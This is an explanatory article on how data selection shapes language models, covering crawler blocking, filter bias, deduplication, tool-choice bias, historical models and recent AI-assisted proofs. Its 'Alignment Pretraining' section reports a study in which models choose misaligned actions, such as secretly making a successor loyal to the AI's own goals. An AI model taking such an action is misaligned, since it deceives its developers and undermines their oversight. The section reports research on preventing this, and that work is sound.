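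The web is already a selective record of language. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) cite an estimate that English accounts for 50–60% of web content. It made up about 93% of the training text for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2. Everyday spoken English rarely reaches the web. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters on texts in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Eleven of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations than song lyrics or tweets. But few such transcripts are online, so the team suggests that the sources of the text may matter more than the filters.

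Common Crawl also reaches only part of the web. Between July and September 2026 it recorded 13.4% of all registered German domains and 23.7% of Slovak ones, as Lawenda (2026) reports in *Who sets the consent signal?*

### Who keeps the crawlers out

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers that may not fetch their pages. Compliance is voluntary, though Common Crawl and the large AI companies generally honour the file. In late summer 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from the million most visited websites and from a further set of news outlets assessed by the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows how many of these sites blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training text.

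| Websites | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Top million | 10.6% |
| Top thousand | 25.2% |
| Shopping sites | 4.0% |
| Rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| – high factual reporting | 55.4% |
| – mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| – low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Suppose high-rated and low-rated outlets had supplied equal amounts of text in total before any blocking, and each outlet had contributed the same amount. Blocking would then leave 44.6% of the high-rated outlets' text and 96.3% of the low-rated outlets' text available, changing the ratio of high-rated to low-rated text from 1:1 to about 1:2.2.

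The actual corpora have changed in the same direction. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from sites with a strongly partisan audience rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not infer that blocking caused this, and two snapshots could differ for many other reasons. But they show that the gap in blocking is new, since in September 2022 sites with balanced and partisan audiences blocked Common Crawl's crawler at similarly low rates, 2.6% and 3.0%. The overall quality of the text has not visibly declined. The share of FineWeb that scores as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

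Some publishers make exceptions for a paying partner. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all allow OpenAI's crawlers while excluding others, so two companies that crawl the same web can collect different newspapers. Other publishers actively block crawlers as well as posting a notice. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 18.0% of reputable news sites appeared to block a crawler identifying itself as Anthropic's, compared with 10.2% of misinformation sites.

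An opt-out need not reflect a decision by the site's owner. Lawenda examined 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found that between 0.7% (Germany) and 3.8% (Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. Much of the difference comes from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Its default setting forbids AI training, and about 60% of its Czech shops carry that signal. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. Where owners must turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% do. One company's default can therefore remove thousands of Czech shops from the training data of every developer that respects the signal.

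Estimates of how many sites opt out are also prone to selection bias, because a list of sites derived from Common Crawl omits most of the sites that block its crawler. Lawenda compared the Slovak list with a random sample from the national domain registry. In the sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, but only 2.94% of those on the list did, so the list understates the opt-out rate by about a third.

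### What the filters remove

Developers discard most of the text they crawl from the web. They usually start by filtering with a language detector, then remove offensive text with a list of forbidden words or a classifier, and rank the rest by quality. Quality often means resemblance to a reference collection such as Wikipedia. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites this definition of quality as one way developers' own values enter the model.

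C4 exists in versions filtered with and without its list of forbidden words, so the two can be compared. Deas and colleagues found that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language, whose share of the corpus fell from 0.11% to 0.07%. Documents identified this way make up roughly 0.03% of FineWeb but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which was selected from it.

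The team also compared how the 16 filters scored web texts in African American Language and in the English typical of white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, so a formal reference collection does not always produce this bias.

These counts are rough. The classifier learned from tweets, and when native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts it flagged, they saw features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Even among texts in the filtered C4 with these features, the annotators judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some were corporate advertising. Some of what the list removed was also no loss, since the annotators found inappropriate and stereotyping texts more often in the unfiltered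 version.

Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. One quality classifier in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that other filters had marked as harmful, so a harmful sentence was more likely to survive than an average one. In the same benchmark, filters based on word lists and harm classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

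Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied which people such filters affect. They ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl and kept the 72,659 that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people, 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%).

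Every sentence in the set had already triggered a filter, so these percentages show which filters flagged sentences about which groups, not how often a sentence about Central Americans gets flagged. The human check is more informative. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged.

### Licences, copies and mixing weights

Developers who want to be sure of their rights also select text by its copyright status. The Dutch project GPT-NL accepts only text whose licence permits commercial use without conditions on the resulting model. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), the team explains that this rules out Wikipedia because its licence requires derivative works to carry the same licence, and a court might one day decide that a language model is a derivative work of its training text. The team instead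 turned entries from Wikidata, a free database of facts, into Dutch sentences and had a language model rewrite them.

Selecting text by licence also favours old text, because its copyright has expired. Common Corpus, a large collection of freely usable text, has about 8 billion tokens of Dutch, most of it around 140 years old. GPT-NL's own archive material is at least a century old. To balance this, the GPT-NL team got permission to crawl certain modern sites and translated YouTube transcripts into Dutch.

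Removing duplicates changes which frequencies a model learns. A press release carried by fifty websites counts fifty times in a raw crawl but once after deduplication, so the model learns how common a statement is among distinct documents, regardless of how widely each was copied. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies in a medical corpus, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, used MinHash, a standard method. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five units, such as words, then applies 256 functions that each turn every run into a scrambled number. It keeps the smallest number from each function. The share of these numbers that match between two documents estimates how much their runs overlap, and the team treated an overlap of 85% as duplication. This removed 16.4% of the articles from *Nature*'s open-access journals and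 10.6% of the medRxiv preprints, but only 0.7% of the abstracts.

The last decision before training is how much of each source to use. GPT-NL's public corpus is meant to prioritize Dutch, but it contains 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of code and 48 billion of German and Danish. If a developer used every token once, Dutch would make up 7% of the mix. Developers can repeat a scarce source to raise its weight, as the Olmo 3 team did with text it rated highly, but repetition adds no new sentences.

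### American English as the default

Nayeem and Rafiei traced one preference, between American and British English, through this whole process. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, including spellings such as *-ize* and *-ise* and different words for the same thing. For longer texts, they wrote a scoring method that compares how often short phrases appear in the American and British parts of Google Books. It correctly classified 93% of 1,500 test passages from an American and a British news source.

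| What they examined | Share American |
|---|---|
| Six pretraining corpora (phrase score) | 72–80% |
| 21 post-training data sets (word pairs) | 76% overall, 65–90% by data set |
| Ten models answering factual questions in "English" | 69–79% |
| The same models asked for "British English" | 42–70% |

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also favours American forms. In the nine tokenizers tested, British vocabulary needed 13% to 19% more tokens than the American equivalents. Tokenizers can carry this preference from one company to another. StableLM-2 comes from a British developer, but its tokenizer splits every word in the test as GPT-4's does.

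Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the models gave American forms a higher probability than British ones, using pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and had the same number of tokens. All ten models tested, a base and a post-trained version from each of five families, gave the British sentence a lower probability. The gap was larger after post-training in every family. This increase is consistent with the post-training data, in which the American share reaches 87% for preferred and rejected responses on safety, but other changes in post-training could also explain it.

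Without further instructions, the models write American English about as often as it appears in their training text, roughly as one would expect from log loss. A request for British English is evidence that partly overrides this prior. The request lowered GPT-4o's share of American English from 79% to 45%, but StableLM-2's only from 74% to 70%.

Whether this is selection bias depends on the target distribution. The corpora may accurately represent English on the web, but they are less likely to represent the people who use English, many of whom live in countries such as India and Nigeria, where schools and courts adopted British conventions. The study measures neither population. It also cannot show which stage causes the preference, because the preference appears at every stage and nobody changed one stage while holding the others fixed.

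### Changing what a model reads

Many AI systems can call external tools, and several providers often offer tools that do the same job. In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests for each of ten groups of five interchangeable tools, rotating the order in which the tools were listed. An unbiased model would choose each tool 20% of the time. All seven models they compared either strongly favoured certain tools or tended to pick from a particular place in the list, and most favoured the same tools.

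The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description resembled the request, but a linear model with this and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation. The team therefore tested whether exposure in training could also create a preference. They continued pretraining Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 3.5 million tokens filled with the description of a single tool for identifying languages. The model chose that tool 0.6% of the time before this training, 12.2% a third of the way through, and 12.8% at the end.

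The requests and the competing tools stayed the same, so the additional training caused the change. The effect was large in relative terms, but most of it came early, and the tool remained below its fair share of 20% even after such one-sided training. The experiment, which used one tool and one small model, shows that exposure can shift a choice, but not how much of the existing favouritism came from pretraining.

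Maslenkova and colleagues changed the whole corpus instead. They trained three types of model separately on their medical collection and on two general corpora, FineWeb and SlimPajama, using 89 billion tokens for each model. The nine models then completed opening phrases from Wikipedia articles about people of different genders and ethnic groups, and a classifier labelled each completion positive, neutral or negative.

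Models trained on FineWeb tended to write more positively about every ethnic group than Wikipedia does. Those trained on medical text were generally more neutral about ethnic groups and showed no significant change by gender. Each type of model was trained on each of the three corpora, so architecture cannot explain these differences. However, the corpora differ in subject, style and tokenizer as well as in how they describe people. A model trained on journal articles may sound neutral about everyone simply because journal articles are written in a neutral style.

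### How stories about AI affect a model's conduct

Pretraining text includes a great deal of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems could deceive their developers. If a chatbot's instructions begin by identifying it as an AI assistant, this writing could influence what it does next. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text.

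The team trained the first model on the unfiltered text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the total, and replaced them by repeating other documents. They trained the third and fourth models on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The AI does the wrong thing in the third model's documents and the right thing in the fourth's. These documents took many forms, including news articles and film plots, and made up about 1% of the training text.

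The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one example, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the scenarios, and the additional documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents for them.

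| Base model | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI writing removed | 31% | 22% |
| Plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the unfiltered model was not far from chance. Adding stories of misbehaving AI brought it to about chance on the scenarios those stories covered and had no effect on the rest, which is weak evidence that such stories make a model misbehave. The results for good behaviour are much clearer. The fourth model fell far below chance, even on scenarios for which it had read no matching documents. Removing AI writing also helped, but much less than adding good examples.

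All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Afterwards, the differences from pretraining were smaller but had not disappeared. When the instructions also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. The model pretrained on text about misbehaving AI ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. The team suggests that clear examples of a behaviour in pretraining may make it easier for post-training to suppress that behaviour.

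Adding the documents late in pretraining also worked. Another model received 500 million tokens of good examples only in the last 1% of its pretraining. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. But average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Since the models shared a design and most of their training text, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than an audit. Its weak point is that conduct was measured by having a model choose between two described actions, and a model that picks the right description may still act differently over a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues describe their test as measuring what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. They trained each version only once, and their post-training left out the reinforcement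 learning that leading developers now use. The good examples also did not prevent a known problem in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

### Word frequency and test scores

Selection affects what a model can do as well as how it behaves. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, asked how much of a model's score on a test one can predict just by counting words. They compared the word frequencies Q(w) in a test with the frequencies P(w) in a corpus through the cross-entropy

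H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w)

which is lower when the corpus frequently uses the words that the test uses. If a word makes up 1% of the test and is four times as common in one corpus as in another, it lowers the first corpus's cross-entropy by 0.01 × log₂ 4 = 0.02 bits.

The team trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters on four corpora. On each of ten tests, corpora with lower cross-entropy tended to produce more accurate models. FineWeb-Edu did best on school science, but the older and supposedly inferior C4 did best on two tests of everyday situations. The quality of a corpus therefore depends on the task. Nearly every word in the tests occurred in every corpus, so the corpora differed in proportions rather than support, at least at the level of single words.

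This first result is a correlation, because the corpora differ in many ways. The team then ranked the documents within one corpus, DCLM, by how much each raised or lowered the cross-entropy for a group of seven tests. They trained each model on 70 billion tokens from the best 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the documents. Average accuracy on the seven tests rose with each stricter selection, by about 14 percentage points per bit. Average accuracy on four other tests showed no trend.

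Selecting text to match a test improves results on that test without making the model better in general. Documents that share a test's words also tend to share its subject and style. The experiment changes all of these together, so it doesn't show that word frequency itself causes the improvement.

### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the team estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few supporting documents.

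Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic in 2022. Models were more accurate on sums and products whose numbers were common in the training text. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. In 2024 Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues extended the idea to models that connect images with text. For accuracy on a concept to rise linearly, the number of training examples of it had to grow exponentially. All these models are far behind current ones, so the accuracy figures are of historical interest, but the question of what the correlation means is still relevant.

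Frequency could be a proxy for difficulty. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes sums easier for people too, and rare facts may be obscure because they are complicated. Kandpal and colleagues found two pieces of evidence against this explanation. People who were given the relevant documents did not find questions about rare facts harder. The team also removed the documents that supported a sample of questions and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell on questions that had previously had many supporting documents, although the questions were as difficult as before.

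The retraining test answers the objection about difficulty, but not a related one about documentation. A fact that appears in a thousand documents is usually stated in many different ways, next to related facts that help confirm it, and removing all the documents removes this variety too. Isolating the effect of frequency would require varying the number of documents while keeping their content similar. The tool experiment by Blankenstein and colleagues comes closer to this, and it found that the benefit of further exposure levelled off early. Repeating one statement may therefore help less than the counts for well-documented facts suggest.

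A search tool can put a document containing the answer into the model's input. A clear statement there should outweigh the implicit prior, and Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieving documents made accuracy depend less on pretraining counts. The tool still has to be able to find the fact, and the model has to choose a suitable tool. Scrambling or swapping the tools' descriptions changed that choice in tests by Blankenstein and colleagues.

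## Can language models solve problems their training text does not cover?

A search tool can help a language model with a rare fact only if someone has written the fact down. No document contains the answer to an unsolved problem, so the model has to work it out using what it learned from other problems. How hard this is depends on what is new about the problem.

Suppose a pupil has learned to subtract in columns. A problem the pupil has never seen, such as 4,817 − 2,956, is a *new instance* of a known rule. Subtracting and then writing the result in Roman numerals may be a *new combination* of known steps. If the pupil knows only the numbers from zero upwards, 2 − 3 needs a *new concept*, negative numbers.

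A new instance lies among the training examples or close to them. A new combination can lie outside the training support even though each of its parts lies inside, like a storm with a familiar duration and a familiar peak that never occurred together. A new concept seems to need something that the examples do not contain even in parts, but it can be hard to distinguish from a new combination. For example, mathematicians can build negative numbers out of pairs of positive ones, with (2, 3) standing for 2 − 3. A new concept may therefore be a combination that nobody had thought of using, and some disagreements about whether AI can produce new concepts are about whether such combinations count.

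### A controlled failure

In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested it with an artificial language, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The language has two operations on short strings of letters. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the final one.

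| Pairs of operations in training | Pair in the test | Steps and answer both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation–rotation | Rotation–rotation | 100% |
| Rotation–rotation, rotation–shift, shift–rotation | Shift–shift | 0.01% |
| Rotation–rotation | Rotation–shift | 0% |
| Rotation–rotation | Shift–shift | 0% |

The second row tests a new combination. The model had seen shift in first place and in second place, but never twice in a row. It always got the intermediate string right but almost never got the final answer right.

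In another test, a model trained only on rotation–shift had to do shift–rotation. It got every final answer right and every written chain of steps wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so a model that carries out the familiar task also gives the right answer to the unfamiliar one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the written steps imitate patterns from training and are not logical inference.

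Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained only on tasks with a given number of steps could not do tasks with a different number. Inserting, deleting or replacing a token in the question lowered accuracy, with insertion lowering it the most. However, further training in which the unseen operations made up 0.015% of the data was generally enough for the model to learn them quickly.

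The team supports its account with a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · TV + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A test that contains only unseen pairs has TV = 1, so the right-hand side is at least 2B. Since no loss can exceed B, the bound then holds however well or badly the model does, so it does not predict that the model will fail on new combinations.

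### Do the results carry over to large models?

The two results of 0% are weak evidence about reasoning, because neither a model nor a person could learn what the label for shift means without seeing shift applied. The result for shift–shift is more informative, because the training data contained everything the model needed. But three pairs of operations are so few that a model can fit them equally well with three separate procedures or with one general rule for chaining operations, just as a list of two strings fitted the toy data on blocks of 0s and 1s. A corpus with thousands of operations in many orders should favour the general rule much more strongly.

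Zhao and colleagues tested whether model size matters. The models they trained from scratch ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and behaved similarly. So did two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, after further training on the artificial tasks. Within this range, size alone evidently does not solve the problem. However, testing a model after further training on a few artificial pairs mostly measures what those pairs teach. It gives a large model little chance to use what it learned from its original corpus, which it could do if the question explained each operation in words.

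The researchers hypothesise that success depends on the distance between training data and question, not on architecture or scale. They acknowledge that their symbols leave out much of the richness of natural language, and that nobody can measure how far a question lies from a commercial model's undisclosed training data. The second limitation makes the hypothesis hard to test, because whenever a large model solves a hard problem, a defender can reply that the problem must have been closer to the training data than it looked. Mossel, in *The Refutability Gap*, raises the opposite difficulty, that without searchable training data, outsiders cannot verify that a model's discovery is new.

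### Language models that stop at a date

One way around both difficulties is to train a *historical language model*, which learns only from text from before a chosen date, so anything invented later should be missing from its corpus. Talkie was probably the largest such model when it appeared in April 2026, with 13 billion parameters and a training corpus of 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie* how they collected its books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

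Researchers tested whether models trained on old text, with no knowledge of digital computers, could learn to program. Each model saw a few short Python programs and then had 100 attempts at each new problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains a great deal of code. They improved slowly but steadily with more training computation, and all their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

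In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but the test counts a problem as solved if any of the 100 attempts works, so a model that copied the example with small random changes would also succeed now and then. At most, the test shows that Talkie can handle new instances and very short combinations.

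Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin", a model with the same design and training computation but trained on the web collection FineWeb. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language understanding and numeracy but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The team suspects that the rest comes from differences in subject matter and errors in scanned text. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

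Talkie does better than the twin on questions about the past. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models which of several answers best fitted a particular setting between 1831 and 1930. Talkie gave the highest probability to the right answer in 39.5% of questions about missing phrases and sentences, compared with 18.2% for the twin. For knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%. Part of this advantage may come from memorisation, because many of the questions come from a collection of digitised library books, and talkie's builders drew on the work of the same digitisation project. When models had to write their own answers, those trained only on old text could not compete with commercial models.

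Keeping later facts out of the training text is hard because old books carry modern introductions and footnotes, and some modern documents carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with an anachronism classifier, but talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its later training added modern influence too, because Anthropic's Claude judged its answers.

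Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. They taught the model to follow instructions using only answers built from the words of an old source passage and a short list of common function words. They then measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to events after its cutoff, whereas a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat across the centuries. The team still considers it difficult to remove every trace of later knowledge.

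A stricter cutoff leaves less text. The table shows Luo and colleagues' results on two sets of multiple-choice school science questions. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
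| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of these questions may involve science that the older models could not have read about. Even so, a model that barely beats guessing on school science is unlikely to discover new physics. If it fails, the cause could be its small size and badly scanned training text, so the failure is not evidence about language models in general.

### The 1911 test

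Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model can discover one of Einstein's theories when trained on text that predates it. In the version that Levine and colleagues quote, a model trained on text up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, on its own. *The Einstein test* describes a version in which the model is trained on text from before 1905, receives the measurements that were puzzling at the time, and has to find special relativity. Hassabis said in May 2026 that current systems "clearly can't" make such discoveries.

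A hobbyist has tried something similar with a model trained on text from before 1900, hoping it would rediscover relativity and quantum theory. Some of its output hinted at relativity, but it also explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers". Such hints are hard to interpret because the person who picks them out already knows the right answer. If a model writes thousands of speculations about light and gravity, a few will resemble Einstein's by chance. Picking out those few is again selection on the outcome, applied to the model's answers instead of its training data.

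Asking for a number that nobody knew at the training cutoff would avoid this problem. In 1911 Einstein published a calculation that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds, but general relativity gives about 1.7. A model trained on the literature up to 1911 might repeat 0.83, but it could calculate 1.7 if it had found the new theory.

The choice of year also changes what the test measures. Einstein had the central physical idea of general relativity, that acceleration mimics gravity, in 1907. A model trained on physics journals up to 1911 could read the idea there and would still have to find the right mathematics, while a model with a cutoff before 1907 would have to find both. An English-only corpus might omit Einstein's German papers, which would make even the 1911 test harder.

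### The argument that language models can't jump

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) centres on the distinction between having the idea and working out its consequences. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of inference. Induction finds general rules in many cases, deduction derives the consequences of given rules, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising observation. Einstein described discovery as a "jump" from experience to new axioms, followed by deduction. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but cannot make the jump.

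The strongest form of the argument that they cannot uses Einstein's discovery of general relativity and works by elimination. Training improves a model by reducing its errors, but in 1907 Newton's theory of gravity made almost none. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers explained with an undiscovered planet. Training a system to fit the data would not have led it to a new theory of space and time, because adding a planet was a simpler repair. Einstein also could not have deduced his new axioms, because they did not follow from the old theory. He must therefore have found them some other way. Zahavy believes he did so by imagining the physical sensations of a person in free fall or in an accelerating box, which a system trained on text cannot do.

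The first half of this argument is the familiar problem that many theories fit the same data. Zahavy supports it with *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. The network accurately predicted the planets' later positions. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force acting on a planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics. But the formula that best described its outputs was meaningless, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

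A model can predict a planet's path without representing force. An orbit around a single star is an ellipse, so a network that identifies the ellipse and the planet's speed along it can continue the path. The experiment therefore shows that very accurate prediction does not guarantee that a model has found the underlying law. It leaves open whether a model could find the law, because the network received only coordinates and the training loss rewarded only correct positions.

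The second half of Zahavy's argument is weaker. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) point out that Max Planck introduced E = hν, the formula that ties the energy of light to its frequency, in 1900 without imagining any bodily sensation. They propose that language models instead lack a physical mechanism that gives errors serious enough consequences to force a system to revise its beliefs. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) lists several historical sources of new mathematical rules, including existing practices that someone made precise, analogies from outside and hidden structure in a distant field. A system that works only with text could in principle use any of these.

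Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and could notice that Newton's instantaneous gravity clashes with theories in which effects spread through fields. That clash prompted Einstein's work, so he did have an error signal, though it came from an inconsistency between theories rather than from a measurement. Zahavy's remaining claim is that a model could not choose the right new axiom to resolve the clash. He supports this with a historical case but no experiment.

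*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests a small part of the jump, the ability to give up a standard answer. It takes problems that have a standard answer and adds constraints that rule it out. Three commercial models gave the standard answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and a correct alternative in 159 of 162 trials with them. Clear evidence in the prompt therefore overrode even a very strong implicit prior. But the researchers supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which assumption to give up.

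### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics provided much harder tests. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero), except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This would determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that a research version of Claude attempted the problem and failed, but improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis.

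On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that still has most of the same consequences. The proof required no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although mathematicians had long expected that it would. The number theorist Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

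On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. Rubinstein (2026) separately checked all 175,187 files in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

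No training corpus could have contained the proof reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. The corpus did contain the problem, more than 160 years of partial results, and the tools that the proof uses. Alpöge's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length, gives some idea of how the new work drew on the old. Alpöge had combined two very different ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem.

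The argument derives from one by Sergei Stepanov that settles a related hypothesis, in which functions replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on zeros repeated many times, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof imitates this repetition with a long chain of *theta lifts*, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

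By this description, much of the proof combines known tools in a new way, on a scale that no person had attempted. It is still unclear whether the proof also contains new concepts. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that at first glance the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of it is deep new theory and how much is existing technique. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but the guide still takes the central inequality from the Lean code and reduces it to thirteen statements that the guide does not prove.

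Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest figures of the five. This fits the idea that AI's advantage lies in combining areas that few people know together. The evidence is rough because the sorting was automatic, Zador is not a mathematician, and only one of the other four proofs came from AI. The code may also contain much unnecessary material. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge himself called it "full of garbage" and expects the argument to become much simpler.

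It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Alpöge chose the approach. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) does not know how much of Alpöge's record reflects skill in using AI and how much reflects better models and more computation. The proof therefore shows what a model can do with an expert's guidance but does not measure what it can do alone.

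### Why checking makes search possible

Computer checking does more than confirm the final result. It also lets a system make use of ideas that the model proposes only rarely. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model proposes y in response to a problem x. If a checker discards every invalid proposal, the accepted ones follow the distribution

p(y | x, accepted) = p(y | x) / P(accepted | x) for valid y, and 0 for all others

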